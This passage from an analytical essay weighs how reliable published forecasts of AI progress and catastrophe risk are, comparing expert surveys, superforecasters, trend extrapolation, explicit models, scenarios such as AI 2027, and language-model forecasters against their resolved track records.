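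Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from scoring rules is weaker. They say that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range, because the log score heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something that happens. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 percent. The log score rewards reporting the average, about 3.4 percent, even though the middle value is 0.1. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that the rule rewards the average, but suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we mean by a belief. But an insurer who had to cover the loss would also need the average. A high average from a wide range of possibilities is therefore a proper estimate and needn't be an exaggeration.

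They leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is a view about who must justify a policy, not evidence about the size of the error. They also advise anyone who trusts the tournament at all to prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, because specialists usually forecast worse than trained generalists. But the specialists did better on the four AI questions.

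Defenders of these forecasts say that disagreement among forecasters and changes in their estimates are useful in themselves. The Metaculus crowd put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. That rise was informative, but the forecasters were reacting to troop movements. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any comparable evidence exists for extinction from AI, and they warn that the published medians from 2022 may become the starting point for later forecasts.

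Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that numerical risk estimates mislead officials. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent, while they would reserve the word for an estimate about a thousand times lower. And because billions of lives are at stake, multiplying the harm by its probability can justify drastic measures even at 1 percent. They want policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible.

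One objection is that calling the risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a less precise one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts of the risk are so unreliable. The essay leaves that question to a later installment.

Another reader raised a problem for both sides, which is that AI risk has no natural baseline. The baseline for an asteroid is what would happen if nobody did anything, but people build AI and try to make it controllable as an ordinary part of making a product. Turner said of the one-in-three estimate that "it depends on what we do next". A single probability therefore combines the danger with a guess about how people will respond, so a government choosing a policy needs two estimates, one with the policy and one without. The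 white paper behind the language-model forecasts includes some preliminary estimates of this kind.

These arguments support a narrower conclusion than the essay's. No published probability of extinction is reliable enough to justify a costly restriction on its own. The estimates may still be useful for deciding what to study or prepare for, and someone who sets them aside still has to act on some belief about the risk.

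### How each method has scored

The table lists what forecasters or evaluators have been able to check for each method up to late 2026.

| Method | What has resolved | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Tournament questions on AI | 4 | Average of 24.6% on what happened |
| Superforecaster panels | The same four questions | 4 | Average of 9.7% on what happened |
| Trend extrapolation | All resolved tournament questions | 38 | Beat individuals, level with the crowd's median |
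| Explicit models | The dates they predict | 0 | None yet |
| Scenarios | AI 2027's predictions for 2025 | One year's worth | About 65 to 75% of the predicted pace |
| Language models | ForecastBench, on short-run questions | Many | Close to superforecasters |

The tournament's experts argued for months, while most respondents to large expert surveys answer quickly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of human jobs, although the two questions describe nearly the same world. So a survey's headline date may depend more on the wording of the question than on the experts' knowledge.

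Volunteers can do better on narrow questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, on ten questions about 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exact for two of the five benchmarks. They predicted 40 percent on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7, and 1.1 on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, where it was 1.13. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, they predicted 62 percent and the result was 82. They expected leading AI companies to have yearly revenue of 16 billion dollars, about half the actual 30.4 billion, and overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

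Three of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings. The median forecasts were 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. Multiplied together, those forecasts gave this result a probability of 11.7 percent, slightly less than the 12.5 percent from forecasting 50 percent on each question. So the volunteers were good at predicting test scores but poor at predicting when a model would count as dangerous, which is closer to what matters for risk.

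Half the volunteers expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and they scored about the same as those who expected it later. Three-quarters of the volunteers thought that such machines had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to something extremely bad. A good year of forecasting benchmarks is therefore not evidence for that view, since the less worried volunteers forecast the same benchmarks.

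Trend extrapolation did well on the tournament's slow-moving questions, but in AI it is hard to know which trend to extend. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that forecasts made early in 2025 were often too low because they fell between the old trend and the new one. Many of the volunteers in Epoch AI's study assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold. Benchmark scores can't rise above 100 percent, so extending a straight line eventually gives impossible scores. AI catastrophes have no trend to extend, so the method can only predict that none will happen.

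Explicit models calculate a date from stated assumptions. Ajeya Cotra's model estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, using the computation of the human brain as a guide. Cotra's own inputs gave about 2050 and later 2040, but the tournament superforecasters' inputs gave about 2090, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The model's structure was the same, so the 50-year gap between 2040 and 2090 came from the inputs. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a more recent model that predicts when AI will be so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The original version relied on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Nobody can score either model's forecast yet, but an evaluator can check the inputs every few months. Models of the risk itself are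 at an earlier stage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out what such models should do, and the result is a list of open questions.

Scenarios describe how events might unfold and when. The best known, AI 2027, described how AI might automate programming and then research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change that the scenario expected to take 12 months would take about 18. In July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent. They were grading their own scenario, but they chose the stricter way to average, since averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 percent even in February. The scenario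 forecast that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of 38 billion dollars by September 2026, but Anthropic's was around 65 billion by then.

Another scenario, the essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that open-source models would fade, as wrong. The State of AI Report has the longest public record. It has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

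Scorecards like these give limited information about forecasting skill. The predictions carry no probabilities, so a forecaster can raise the hit rate by choosing safer ones. A hit rate of 48 percent could be good if the predictions were surprising and poor if they were obvious. To judge it, readers would need to know what another forecaster, or a simple rule, would have said about the same 69 predictions. The scenarios' most important claims, about what happens once AI can do AI research, also come last, so readers can so far check only the least dramatic parts.

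Language models have the largest record of any method, but on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's main reason for taking the models' risk estimates seriously is its paper *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human side of the comparison is a single round of forecasts from 2024. Even if the models have reached parity on short-run questions, that is little evidence that they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. The four models in the institute's risk forecasts put that chance between 1.5 and 7.5 percent. They were probably trained on many of the same published estimates, so any agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent estimates.

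No method in the table has a scored forecast of an AI catastrophe. A method's record of forecasting the pace of AI progress might still count in its favor, as it does for people, but that record doesn't directly test its risk estimate.

### What to ask an AI forecaster

A good record on AI questions is evidence that a forecaster will also do well on similar questions over the next year or two. The evidence is stronger when the record covers more separate surprises. Someone who predicted 20 benchmark scores correctly because they expected fast progress may have been right about only one thing. A record that also includes revenue, regulation, public opinion and the adoption of AI at work is better, because those don't all move together. The record should be compared with forecasts from a simple trend and from other people who answered the same questions at the same time.

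For the risk itself, a reader can ask for the probability of an event people could count, by a given date, with separate estimates for fast and slow progress. The forecaster's record of predicting the pace of progress supports a high estimate if that estimate comes from expecting fast progress. That record is almost irrelevant if the forecaster would give a high estimate even for slow progress, and the reader has to judge the argument instead.

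It also helps to combine the forecasts for separate risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, if companies and governments carry on as usual. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85 percent. The LEAP experts were asked about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage, an easier threshold to meet. They gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, which implies about a 16 percent chance by 2031.

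The two results could be consistent if the 18 risks mostly describe the same disaster, or if the 272 experts counted losses that build up gradually instead of in one event. Otherwise one of the two groups is badly wrong. If no such event happens by 2031, the LEAP experts will have given that outcome a probability of about 84 percent, while someone who treated the 18 risks as independent will have given it at most 15 percent. Before then, a reader could ask the 272 experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

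Some questions due by 2030 will not help choose between forecasters. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by then, so the outcome will favor neither group. A more useful question, from the 2022 tournament, asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by about 1.1 to 1.
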